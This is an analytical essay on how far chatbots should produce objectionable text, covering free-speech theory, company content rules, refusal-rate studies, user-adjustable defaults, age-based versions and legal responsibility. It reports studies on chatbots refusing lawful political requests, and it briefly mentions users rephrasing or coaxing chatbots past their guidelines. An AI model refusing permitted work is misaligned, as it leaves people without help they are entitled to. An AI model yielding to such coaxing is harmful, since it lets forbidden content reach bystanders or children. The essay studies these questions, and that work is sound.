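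Users can check what a chatbot tells them against other sources. During the Covid-19 pandemic, traffic to untrustworthy news sites rose sharply, but most people still got their information largely from established outlets. Zhang thinks companies will feel pressure even if only some users are careful.

Regulation can weaken that pressure. If new firms can't afford to comply, fewer of them enter the market, and the resulting concentration encourages more regulation. Zhang cites research finding that the European Union's data protection law made digital markets more concentrated. He also points to American broadcasting. The regulator once required stations to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, but it dropped the rule in 1987, after the number of stations and other outlets had grown. He opposes licences and mandatory content bans for chatbots but supports well-designed audits and transparency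 rules, which can help competition work. He would leave privacy and copyright to regulators because he thinks competition handles them less well.

Zhang's argument that competition will reduce harmful content is most convincing for misinformation, because people who get a wrong answer usually want a right one. It is much less convincing for degrading text. If a man asks for a racist joke and gets one he finds funny, he is satisfied, and competition rewards the company that served him. The people who would object took no part in the conversation and have no business to take elsewhere. Someone with permissive views may be content with that outcome, but competition is then meeting demand for such text, which is not the effect Zhang predicts. Switching is also harder when the product is a companion. The users who wrote to Scatter Lab to say they missed Lee Luda could not have got the same chatbot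 from a rival.

### What the companies' rules allow

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) compared the content policies of six chatbots. It was the first of several such comparisons by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank now at Vanderbilt University. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* quotes the main result of the study's prompt test, that most of the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the requests and would often argue one side of a question but not the other. The researchers described that evidence as anecdotal.

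In the latest full edition, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) examined the written rules and the behaviour of eight models. They judged the rules by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows a government to restrict expression only through a clear law, for a recognised purpose such as protecting other people's rights, and no more than is necessary. The treaty does not bind companies, but the researchers wanted one standard for products used worldwide.

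Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, and none met the standard. Only Mistral AI said precisely which groups it protected, and no company stated the legitimate aim behind its rule. DeepSeek prohibited content that was "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". Feinberg would weigh the offence against other considerations, but a ban on whatever is offensive leaves no room for them. Calvet-Bademunt later examined eight providers' rules on disinformation as of 21 January 2026, and again found vague prohibitions and poorly explained harms.

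Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested the models' behaviour by sending each one the same 64 lawful but controversial requests in August and September 2025. They requested the arguments behind a position in 24 cases and a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. Topics included reparations for racism in the United States, transgender athletes and whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. They counted a reply that fulfilled the request as an acceptance, even if it added counterarguments, and one that contradicted the request as a refusal. They also scored each company and model on 27 questions about matters such as policies, training, transparency and the results of this test.

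| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All requests accepted | Overall free-speech score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 58% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | 32% |
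| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 22% |

Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, and the refusals were always on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Since February 2024, the acceptance rate had risen from 46 percent for Google and from 36 percent for Anthropic, though the researchers had also enlarged the set of requests. They sent each request once, in English, with no follow-ups.

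The requests were for political arguments, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would write a racist joke or an obscene story. The overall score measures how freely a company lets its users speak, and a chatbot can score high and still abuse bystanders. Grok came first in the same summer that it posted antisemitic messages. It received 11 of the 16 points for terms and policies, where no other model got more than 7, and xAI was the only company with no rules on hate speech or disinformation.

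The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) offers better evidence for the worry about a few powerful firms. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict it, although the researchers were asking from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law on insulting the monarchy. Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, claiming a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles.

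The Oversight Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell whether the difference came from the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. But any product built on such a model may have the same gaps, and its users may never find out. Mill's argument is much stronger for the would-be protester who loses out here than for someone who wants a racist joke.

### Objections and the permissive replies

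Competition can't correct chatbots if there is too little of it. In 2024 Calvet-Bademunt quoted the head of Britain's competition regulator, who had "real concerns" about the market for the models that chatbots run on. Zhang replies that a few rivals may be enough, since the American communications regulator once judged that two competing broadband providers would discipline each other. People could also download three of the eight models in the 2025 comparison, which were open-weight, and run them without the company's chatbot. But rivals help only if they differ, and the Oversight Board's averages suggest that several companies' models can share a bias.

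The two halves of the permissive case also conflict. If competition is as strong as Zhang believes, a user loses very little when one company refuses a request. Refusals matter a great deal if a few companies control what people can write, but then nobody can count on competition to correct their chatbots' faults.

Many people want limits anyway. Jacob Mchangama, who runs The Future of Free Speech, reports in FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* that the group's global survey found support for strict guardrails on what AI can create. This would not have persuaded Mill, who feared the majority's tastes as much as the government's. A defender of competition can add that companies will supply guardrails to customers who want them and should be free to offer other customers something else.

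Mill's case for hearing even false opinions is harder to apply to private chats. He thought people understand the truth better when they have to defend it, but that requires somebody to argue back. In a private chat nobody else hears the opinion, and the chatbot may simply agree with it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues concede that it is unclear how free-speech standards apply to private exchanges. Zhang answers that users have other sources, which is probably true of most people but less true of someone who spends every evening with one agreeable chatbot. A better reply is that Mill also defended freedom of thought and feeling, which doesn't depend on debate. Nobody expects a diary or a novel to include a rebuttal. On this view, private chats deserve protection as an extension of private thought, even if they do nothing for public understanding.

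Text that one person requests can hurt another, as when a user asks for insults and sends them to a colleague. Those who favor permissiveness hold the sender responsible, because the harm lies in the sending. Calvet-Bademunt would accept stricter rules for a tool that can post comments automatically on Facebook than for a private chatbot. The permissive reply is persuasive when the user could easily have typed the insult, but less so when the chatbot supplies something the user could not have made. Journalists got Meta's Muse to produce explicit images resembling real women, for example, and a woman depicted this way has a complaint before anyone shares the picture. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues take the permissive view but still call safeguards "both natural and necessary" given the risk that people will use chatbots to incite violence, commit crimes or produce child sexual abuse material.

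Children are the hardest case, because Mill limited his principle to adults and a child's request is not the kind of consent Feinberg had in mind. Yet children use the same products, and most of Lee Luda's users were reportedly teenagers. The permissive reply is that companies should keep children out or give them a restricted version, rather than limit adults to what is fit for a twelve-year-old. That requires knowing who is an adult. According to press reports collected by The Future of Free Speech, a US Senate committee voted unanimously in 2026 to advance the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from AI companions and make chatbot users prove their age. Jibran Ludwig of the campaign group Fight for the Future called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks".

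The complaint about age checks is fair, since an adult who has to show identification before asking for an obscene story may decide not to ask. Calvet-Bademunt suggests that companies set a minimum standard and let users choose their own filters beyond it, which would avoid the checks. But a child can switch off a filter as easily as an adult can, so anyone who defends the permissive view must accept either some age checks or some children reading material meant for adults.

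## The case for limits that vary with the user and the setting

The third position on release is close to Calvet-Bademunt's suggestion of a minimum standard plus filters that users choose for themselves. Its supporters want a short list of things that a chatbot will not write for anyone. Everything else would be a default, which the chatbot follows until someone with the authority to change it asks for something different. For example, a chatbot could be polite by default but still insult a user who asks it to.

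This position is a compromise between people who object to degrading chatbots and people who want adults to get what they ask for. Some limits can't be switched off by anyone, and users have a lot of freedom within them. It also fits Feinberg's test, since users choose much of what they read. But somebody has to decide which limits are fixed, and people disagree about that too.

### Who may change what

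OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and updated the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company to giving users as much autonomy as is "safe and feasible".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how this works. Every rule and every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow whichever ranks higher when two of them conflict. A deployer's instructions rank above a user's. (OpenAI calls deployers "developers".)

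| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Only OpenAI | No help with making a bomb |
| User-level default | A deployer or user, by saying so explicitly | Being truthful and objective |
| Guideline-level default | A deployer or user, even by implication | Tone and style |

A user who writes casually may get casual replies without asking for them. But the chatbot shouldn't start slanting its facts because the user seems to hold certain opinions. OpenAI wants users to request that explicitly, so that they can see what has changed. The rule against abusing users is also a default, which users can override by asking the chatbot to mock them.

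OpenAI decided against training its models to obey only the instructions they classify as good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everybody. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI holds that the chatbot should write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the chatbot first raises the ethics of selling tobacco.

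Anthropic's constitution for Claude also has layers. Claude has to weigh the wishes of three parties: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users. Anthropic can add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice, but these should never conflict with the constitution. The Decoder reports that rigid rules now apply only to "hard constraints", which are absolute prohibitions. Elsewhere, Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons for a principle and apply it to unforeseen cases.

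Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on some judgement, since OpenAI also admits that it cannot reduce everything to explicit rules. Anthropic relies on judgement more, which should help with unusual requests but makes it harder for a deployer to know beforehand what the chatbot will write.

### One request in three products

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which soldiers torture a prisoner, with the injuries described closely.

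A general assistant knows very little about who is asking. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a user quotes the February 2025 Model Spec, which ruled out "extreme gore" except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. A story is a creative context, so that rule allows the assistant to write a gory scene. It might reasonably describe the wounds briefly at first and add detail if the user wants more.

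Suppose the same request reaches a tool for novelists. The deployer states in the system prompt that the users are adults writing fiction who don't want warnings or softened endings. The chatbot no longer has to guess, so it can be graphic from the start. But the deployer can't turn off the hard rules. If the prisoner explains how to build a bomb, the chatbot should leave out the working details, because they would also work outside the novel.

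The deployer also depends on the underlying model. *NSFW Model Testing Details*, from the makers of one such tool, Novelcrafter, rates how various models handle dark scenes. For scenes of bullying at low and medium intensity, it rates GPT-5.5 "Uncensored" and Gemini 3.5 Flash "Avoidance". These are a vendor's own ratings, but they suggest that a novelist's freedom can vary with the model as well as with the deployer's instructions.

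A product for teenagers could keep a torture scene but show it through the prisoner's fear and the aftermath. Refusing the whole subject would be a mistake, since a fifteen-year-old may be writing about a war for school. The teenager could choose the style and the point of view but couldn't get the adult version, because the deployer's limit overrides the user's preferences.

All three replies could be right, even though they differ and respond to the same words. The arrangement fails when a product's assumptions about its user are wrong, and nothing in the example prevents the fifteen-year-old from using the novelist's tool.

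### Personalisation within bounds

Companies commonly train models on ratings from paid workers, typically fewer than 100 of them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and cite one project in which five contractors supplied half of the data. They argue that a chatbot trained this way is already personalised, but to the workers rather than the person using it. When researchers asked one such system what a wedding looks like, its answers favoured Western and particularly American weddings.

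In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) consider letting the chatbot adapt to each user as a remedy. An ordinary model assigns the next word a probability p(w_t | w_<t), which depends only on the words before it. In a personalised model, the probability p(w_t | w_<t, U_i) also depends on the user, U_i. Personalisation might affect only the length of the replies, or it might affect the moral and political views in them.

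Most of the benefits bring a matching risk. A chatbot that respects a user's values may also confirm the user's prejudices. One that seems to understand its user better needs personal information and may encourage dependence. Some users would also personalise a chatbot to attack other people. Kirk and colleagues give GPT-4chan as one example of where this could lead.

They therefore proposed three tiers in 2023:

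1. The developer must block text that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence and written child sexual abuse material.
2. The developer or the deployer may add restrictions, and may also add requirements, such as presenting several views on whether cannabis should be legal.
3. Users decide the rest for themselves.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. A chatbot should mostly refuse a request that the top tier forbids, but it might respond to a request that only a company's own policy restricts with a warning or an offer of support.

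Limits that vary with the user are a good answer to the complaint that a few companies impose their taste on everyone, at least for matters that affect only the user. They help less with text about other people. Even if a man's settings show that he wants racist jokes, the people mocked may still have a legitimate complaint. Kirk and colleagues accept this, and would not let users create a racist or extremist chatbot, though a rude or sarcastic one may be fine.

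They leave open what else belongs in each tier, and their own examples show how hard this is to decide. In 2023 they suggested that a chatbot might express different political views, but only within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. In 2024 they said that one company might allow far-right and far-left values and another might forbid them. Tying the top tier to the law doesn't settle what belongs there, because laws differ between countries, and few defenders of free speech would want Thailand's law on insulting the monarchy to apply everywhere.

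### How much people disagree

Who sets the limits matters more when people disagree about which replies are unacceptable. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, tested whether people agree by having many of them rate the same conversations. The conversations came from an earlier project in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the more detailed of two studies, the researchers recruited 123 Americans from a deliberate mix of ages and ethnic groups, and each rated all 350 conversations. They excluded 19 raters whose work looked careless, such as people who had given every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, while most such projects collect three to five.

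The raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any question. Just over 60 percent of the 36,400 ratings were counted as safe, 33 percent as unsafe and 6 percent as unsure.

The company's safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. The experts chose unsafe when the crowd chose safe in 30 percent of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4 percent. A company that follows its experts will therefore block much more than one that follows the majority, at least in conversations like these.

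This doesn't prove that the experts were too strict. They write the guidelines that raters normally follow, and one of the policy questions was whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or a celebrity, which an expert may be quicker to notice. Aroyo and colleagues also could not fully separate sincere disagreement from mistakes. The numbers are weak evidence about ordinary chats, since the researchers chose conversations in which someone was trying to cause trouble. But they show that a panel of three or five people can miss a good deal of disagreement.

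*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, and recorded 8,011 conversations between them and 21 models in late 2023. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest.

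Beforehand, the participants had rated how important certain qualities were in a chatbot, on a hidden scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89, but they disagreed widely about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

The models' rankings also depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice against three others picked at random. Chance alone would give 25 percent, but most people still preferred another model.

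Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Small groups were more likely to choose poorly. When 100 white Americans chose, the average result for the whole population looked slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off.

These results support adjustable defaults, because no single model suited most people. They are much weaker evidence about fixed limits, since someone who prefers one reply to another may not want the other forbidden. Also, the participants were paid online workers who could write English, and the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer.

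### Who sets the outer limits

For now, companies set most of the limits. Governments contribute through criminal law and, in the United States, through federal rules on ideological neutrality. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of people there have written parts of it, but the company approves the final text. Anthropic keeps similar control over its constitution. In an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany credits the constitution with openness and notes that it even discloses that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators.

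For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each was given 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices.

The researchers had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same replies according to it. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

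The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it depends on prompts that OpenAI chose and on a model's reading of an ambiguous document. OpenAI had also trained that model on human preferences, which may have pushed it toward answers people like. The disagreements were over political and sexual content, the subject of much of the argument about objectionable outputs.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns and tested whether a revised Spec would match the public's rankings better. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as how people wanted the chatbot to treat indirect hints of suicidal intent, but could not have handled the responses of a much larger group. OpenAI adopted some proposals after internal review, postponed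 others and rejected the rest. It did not check with the participants that it had understood them.

OpenAI also said that proposals to change rules higher in the hierarchy were less likely to succeed. So the public had the most influence on defaults that users could already change and the least on rules that nobody can change. One reason for this is that participants judged replies one at a time, and might approve of an erotic story, for instance, without having thought about how to keep it from children. But that is a reason to ask people better questions about the hard rules, and perhaps to give them time to discuss the answers.

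### Value dams and flows

Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what to do with the results. A majority vote would count a mild preference as much as a serious objection. An alternative is value-sensitive design, the approach to building technology that Bergman and colleagues applied to chatbots. Designers remove features that some people strongly oppose ("value dams"), even if those people are few, and favour features that many people value ("value flows").

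In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate three things a general assistant might do, and the designers set the dam at 5 percent.

| Behaviour | In favour | Mildly against | Strongly opposed | Majority vote | 5% dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at users who swear first | 42 | 56 | 2 | Remove | Keep |
| Writing jokes that mock disabled people | 55 | 33 | 12 | Keep | Remove |
| Writing graphic torture scenes for a story | 81 | 13 | 6 | Keep | Remove |

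Majority voting and the dam give different results in every case. A majority would rather the chatbot didn't swear, but hardly anyone minds much, so the dam allows swearing. The jokes show why someone might want a dam. Most people like or can tolerate them, but the 12 who strongly object may include most of the disabled people in the group. A majority vote would let everyone else decide how much mockery disabled people should put up with.

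The torture scenes are a harder case, because 81 people want them and six can stop them. The main objection to dams is that they give small groups a veto. In a large country, it would be easy to find 5 percent of people who strongly oppose love stories about gay couples or cartoons of religious leaders. If each group could remove what it hated, there might be little left to write about. Feinberg had the same worry about bans on private conduct.

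Defenders of limits can reply that a limit need not remove a behaviour everywhere. The designers should ask the six objectors why they object. If they dread coming across torture unexpectedly, the assistant can wait for an explicit request before describing it graphically. If they don't want it in a general assistant at all, the deployer of a writing tool for novelists can still offer it there. People who want these scenes lose some convenience, but the six objectors no longer come across the scenes by accident.

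That reply works well for defaults but not for fixed limits, because a limit that applies to every product leaves users no alternative. For fixed limits, a dam should prompt the designers to examine the objection and remove the behaviour only if it wrongs or endangers someone. But then somebody has to judge which objections are good, and counting the people who object was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

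Dams also need many raters. If 5 percent of people strongly object to something, there is a 77 percent chance that a panel of five will include none of them. Even with 100 raters, if only 3 percent of people strongly object, there is still about an 18 percent chance that the sample will reach the 5 percent threshold. DICES had enough raters to make a dam workable, but those raters judged whether replies were safe, not how strongly they objected to them.

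### ChatGPT for Teens

Layers protect people only if the company puts each user in the right layer and the model then behaves as that layer requires. OpenAI's version for teenagers depends on both. OpenAI first added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). On 18 August 2026 it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for them, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

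OpenAI automatically places people in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. This version has stronger safeguards on suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual conversation, according to Dawan Africa (2026). The chatbot also must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Parents get additional controls. An Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, adds in its headline that the chatbot "gives you homework help instead".

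The automatic placement improves on a filter that a child can switch off, and it spares most adults from showing identification. But any estimate of age will sometimes be wrong. Among 1,000 users, 100 of them teenagers, a system that spots 90 percent of the teenagers and mistakes 5 percent of the adults for teenagers would give 10 teenagers the adult version and 45 adults the teenage one. OpenAI could catch more of the teenagers by requiring less evidence to classify a user as one, but it would then restrict more adults. The mistakes would be more serious if OpenAI introduced the adult mode it has postponed, because the two versions would then differ more.

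A teenager placed in the correct age group may still get a reply that the rules forbid. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or teach something that contradicts them, and no training covers every situation. In the company's own tests, newer models followed the Spec better than older ones, though it notes that this is partly because it judged the older models by newer rules.

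Users also try to get around the limits. Kirk and colleagues mention people who had fallen in love with their companions on Replika and Character.AI and tried to coax the chatbots into sexual conversations that the companies' guidelines prohibited. A lonely fifteen-year-old may try just as hard, so a fair test of the teenage version would need long conversations with someone who keeps asking.

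## Who is answerable for what a chatbot says

Suppose a persistent fifteen-year-old gets a reply that the rules forbid. The developer could have trained the model better, the deployer could have kept teenagers out, and the teenager could have stopped asking. Nobody wrote the reply, so each can blame the others. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI systems redistribute responsibility and sometimes obscure it, but do not eliminate it.

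### The developer, the deployer and the user

Arguments for holding someone responsible for a chatbot's output usually rest on how much control they had over it, whether they could have foreseen or prevented it, and whether they benefited from it. Developers, deployers and users can all meet these criteria to some degree.

| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Trains the model and writes its content rules | Writes the system prompt and chooses the audience | Writes the request and decides what to do with the reply |
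| Foresight | Knows how the model behaved in tests | Knows who uses the product and why | Knows what they are trying to get |
| Benefit | Earns fees from deployers or users | Earns subscriptions or attention | Gets the text |
| Prevention | Can retrain the model or withhold it | Can add filters or change models | Can stop asking, or not pass the text on |

A developer affects every product built on its model but has little influence over any one conversation. A user can steer their own conversation but has little effect beyond it. A company that is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, has fewer others to blame for what the chatbot says. Kilcher had hardly anyone else to blame for GPT-4chan's posts, because he trained the model, ran the bots and chose where they posted.

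If someone benefits from a chatbot, that is a better reason to make them pay for the harm it does than to blame them for it. A company that earns money from millions of conversations can afford to compensate the few people those conversations hurt, even if it did nothing wrong.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) reports that legal responsibility for ordinary generative tools typically falls on the user, who controls the result by prompting repeatedly and choosing what to keep. Its example is someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a contract that contains errors. That seems fair, because the user can check the draft before anyone signs it. Holding users responsible would be much less fair when a chatbot insults them, because they can't check the reply without reading the insult.

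### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act otherwise. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator by explaining how it works. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

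Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had told it to make the executive wait. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

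The argument fits Tay better than it fits most current chatbots. Tay kept learning from strangers after its launch. Developers now usually finish training a model before they release it, so they can test the version that users will get. They still can't predict every reply, but they can estimate how often the model goes wrong. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But developers can be to blame for releasing a model that goes wrong too often, even if they can't predict which replies will be bad, just as a brewer is to blame for selling a batch in which one bottle in ten bursts.

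The main reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to release an unpredictable system must answer for that choice. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes this point about autonomous weapons. A commander can't foresee a weapon's particular errors, but knows that it will act on its own and may make some. The weapon would have done nothing if the commander had left it switched off. Matthias partly conceded the point in a footnote, where he wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers.

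*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) compares the makers of such machines to a drunk driver, who may have had too little control at the moment of the crash to deserve direct blame for it, but is to blame for getting into the car. Someone who wasn't at the scene, such as a person who sabotaged the car, can also be to blame. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) lists designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators among those who may bear this indirect blame. If all of them took proper care, the harm may be an accident, like a crash caused by a sober driver with the sun in her eyes.

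Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also warn against assuming that a machine's action calls for as much blame as the same action by a person. The mistake is easy to make with chatbots, because a cruel reply reads as though a cruel person wrote it. They then argue that a responsibility gap is impossible, since blame can't be fitting if there is nobody to blame. This argument is less convincing, because it comes close to ruling out the gap by definition. The comparison with the drunk driver is a better argument, and is enough to show that Matthias gave up too early on holding the makers responsible.

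It may not satisfy the person on the receiving end, who might learn that a careful company's chatbot abused them and that nobody is to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can owe an answer even when they are not at fault. Kiener's example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to walk away. He owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death.

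On Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it. Many people behind an AI system fit that description, so he sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. The practical danger is that each of them may leave the apology to someone else.

### Blame without credit

Users sometimes try to avoid blame by saying that the chatbot did the work. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues explain why this is a better reason to deny users credit than to excuse them from blame. People deserve credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or made a sacrifice, whereas carelessness is enough to make them blameworthy for a bad one.

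For example, a student who types one line into a chatbot and submits the resulting essay deserves little credit if it is good. But if the essay falsely accuses a real person of a crime, the student can't excuse the accusation by saying they typed only one line.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues mainly discuss people who use generated text. Companies are in a different position. They put a great deal of skill into their models, so they can fairly claim some credit for a good reply, but they also have less excuse for a bad one. If a company presents its chatbot's good outputs, such as poems, as its own achievement, it can't easily deny responsibility for slurs the chatbot produces.

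### Three cases

Suppose a man rephrases a request until a chatbot writes a racist tirade, then sends it to a colleague. He wanted that result and could have stopped at any point before sending it. The developer foresaw that people would try this, but it can't block every attempt. Its share of the blame depends on how hard he had to work. If he needed fifty attempts, nearly all the blame is his. If he only had to add "please", the developer bears more of the blame because it hardly tried to stop him, though that does not excuse what he did.

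If a woman asks for help with a cover letter and the chatbot calls her a slur, only the companies can be responsible, because she had no control over the reply and no reason to expect it. If they tested the model seriously and this happens once in a hundred million replies, perhaps neither company is to blame, though in Kiener's sense they still owe her an explanation. If they ignore her complaint and it happens to someone else, they are to blame, because they can no longer say they didn't know.

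In the third case, a deployer's system prompt tells the chatbot to humiliate its users. If the deployer advertises the app as a comedy roast, users have asked for the insults and have little reason to complain. If it advertises the app as a fitness coach, the deployer is to blame, because it chose the abuse, expected it, earned money from it and could have prevented it by deleting one sentence. The developer may share the blame, because it decides which defaults a deployer can switch off. It should not let deployers switch off basic courtesy toward people who haven't asked for insults.

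### Section 230

Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had ruled on how the federal hacking law applies to an AI agent. The court held that a person, not the agent, accesses the computer, but it can be hard to say which person.

In lawsuits over online content, American companies often rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of it, a person defamed in a Facebook comment can usually sue the commenter but not Facebook. The law fits a chatbot's reply much less well, because the user provided the question and strangers provided the training text, but none of them provided the sentence the chatbot generated. The law also counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider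 of that information. A company would have a better argument if its chatbot had quoted a web page word for word.

The question remains unsettled, and none of the three chatbot rulings discussed below depended on it. Section 230 has also become less useful to companies that want to end a lawsuit early. Techdirt explains that in *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit treated it as a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) writes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a company denied this protection at the start of a case can no longer appeal immediately. The ruling concerned posts by social media users, but a chatbot company that raised the same defence in the Ninth Circuit would presumably also have to wait to appeal.

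### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the makers of the companion app Character.AI after her teenage son killed himself. She alleged he had become addicted to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*, and had fallen in love with it. On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

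Conway held that the app was a product for some purposes. According to Goldman, a law professor, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Garcia could bring product claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is fair when the alleged defect is a chatbot's habit of declaring love, but weaker when it is a missing reporting button, which a company can add without changing the chatbot's replies. The ruling gives little help to someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot insulted them, because an insult is an expression.

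The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains.

Conway also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The Free Speech Center reports that she did let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive that output.

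Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and that the real question is whose. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output because developers make expressive choices when they build a model. The digital-rights group EFF adds that the output can reflect users' choices too, and warns that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

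Speakers discussed the same question at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026). Corbin Barthold of NetChoice argued that people have a right to read Aristotle even though he is dead and has no rights. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot of it is not. Her view seems right, because deciding how readily a chatbot should contradict its users is an expressive choice, while deciding not to check their ages is much harder to describe as one.

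Companies can be liable for speech, as newspapers are when they lose defamation cases. If the First Amendment protected chatbot output, the protection would matter most for text that is lawful but degrading, such as a racist joke. A court could do very little about the joke, and people who object to it would have to rely on moral criticism.

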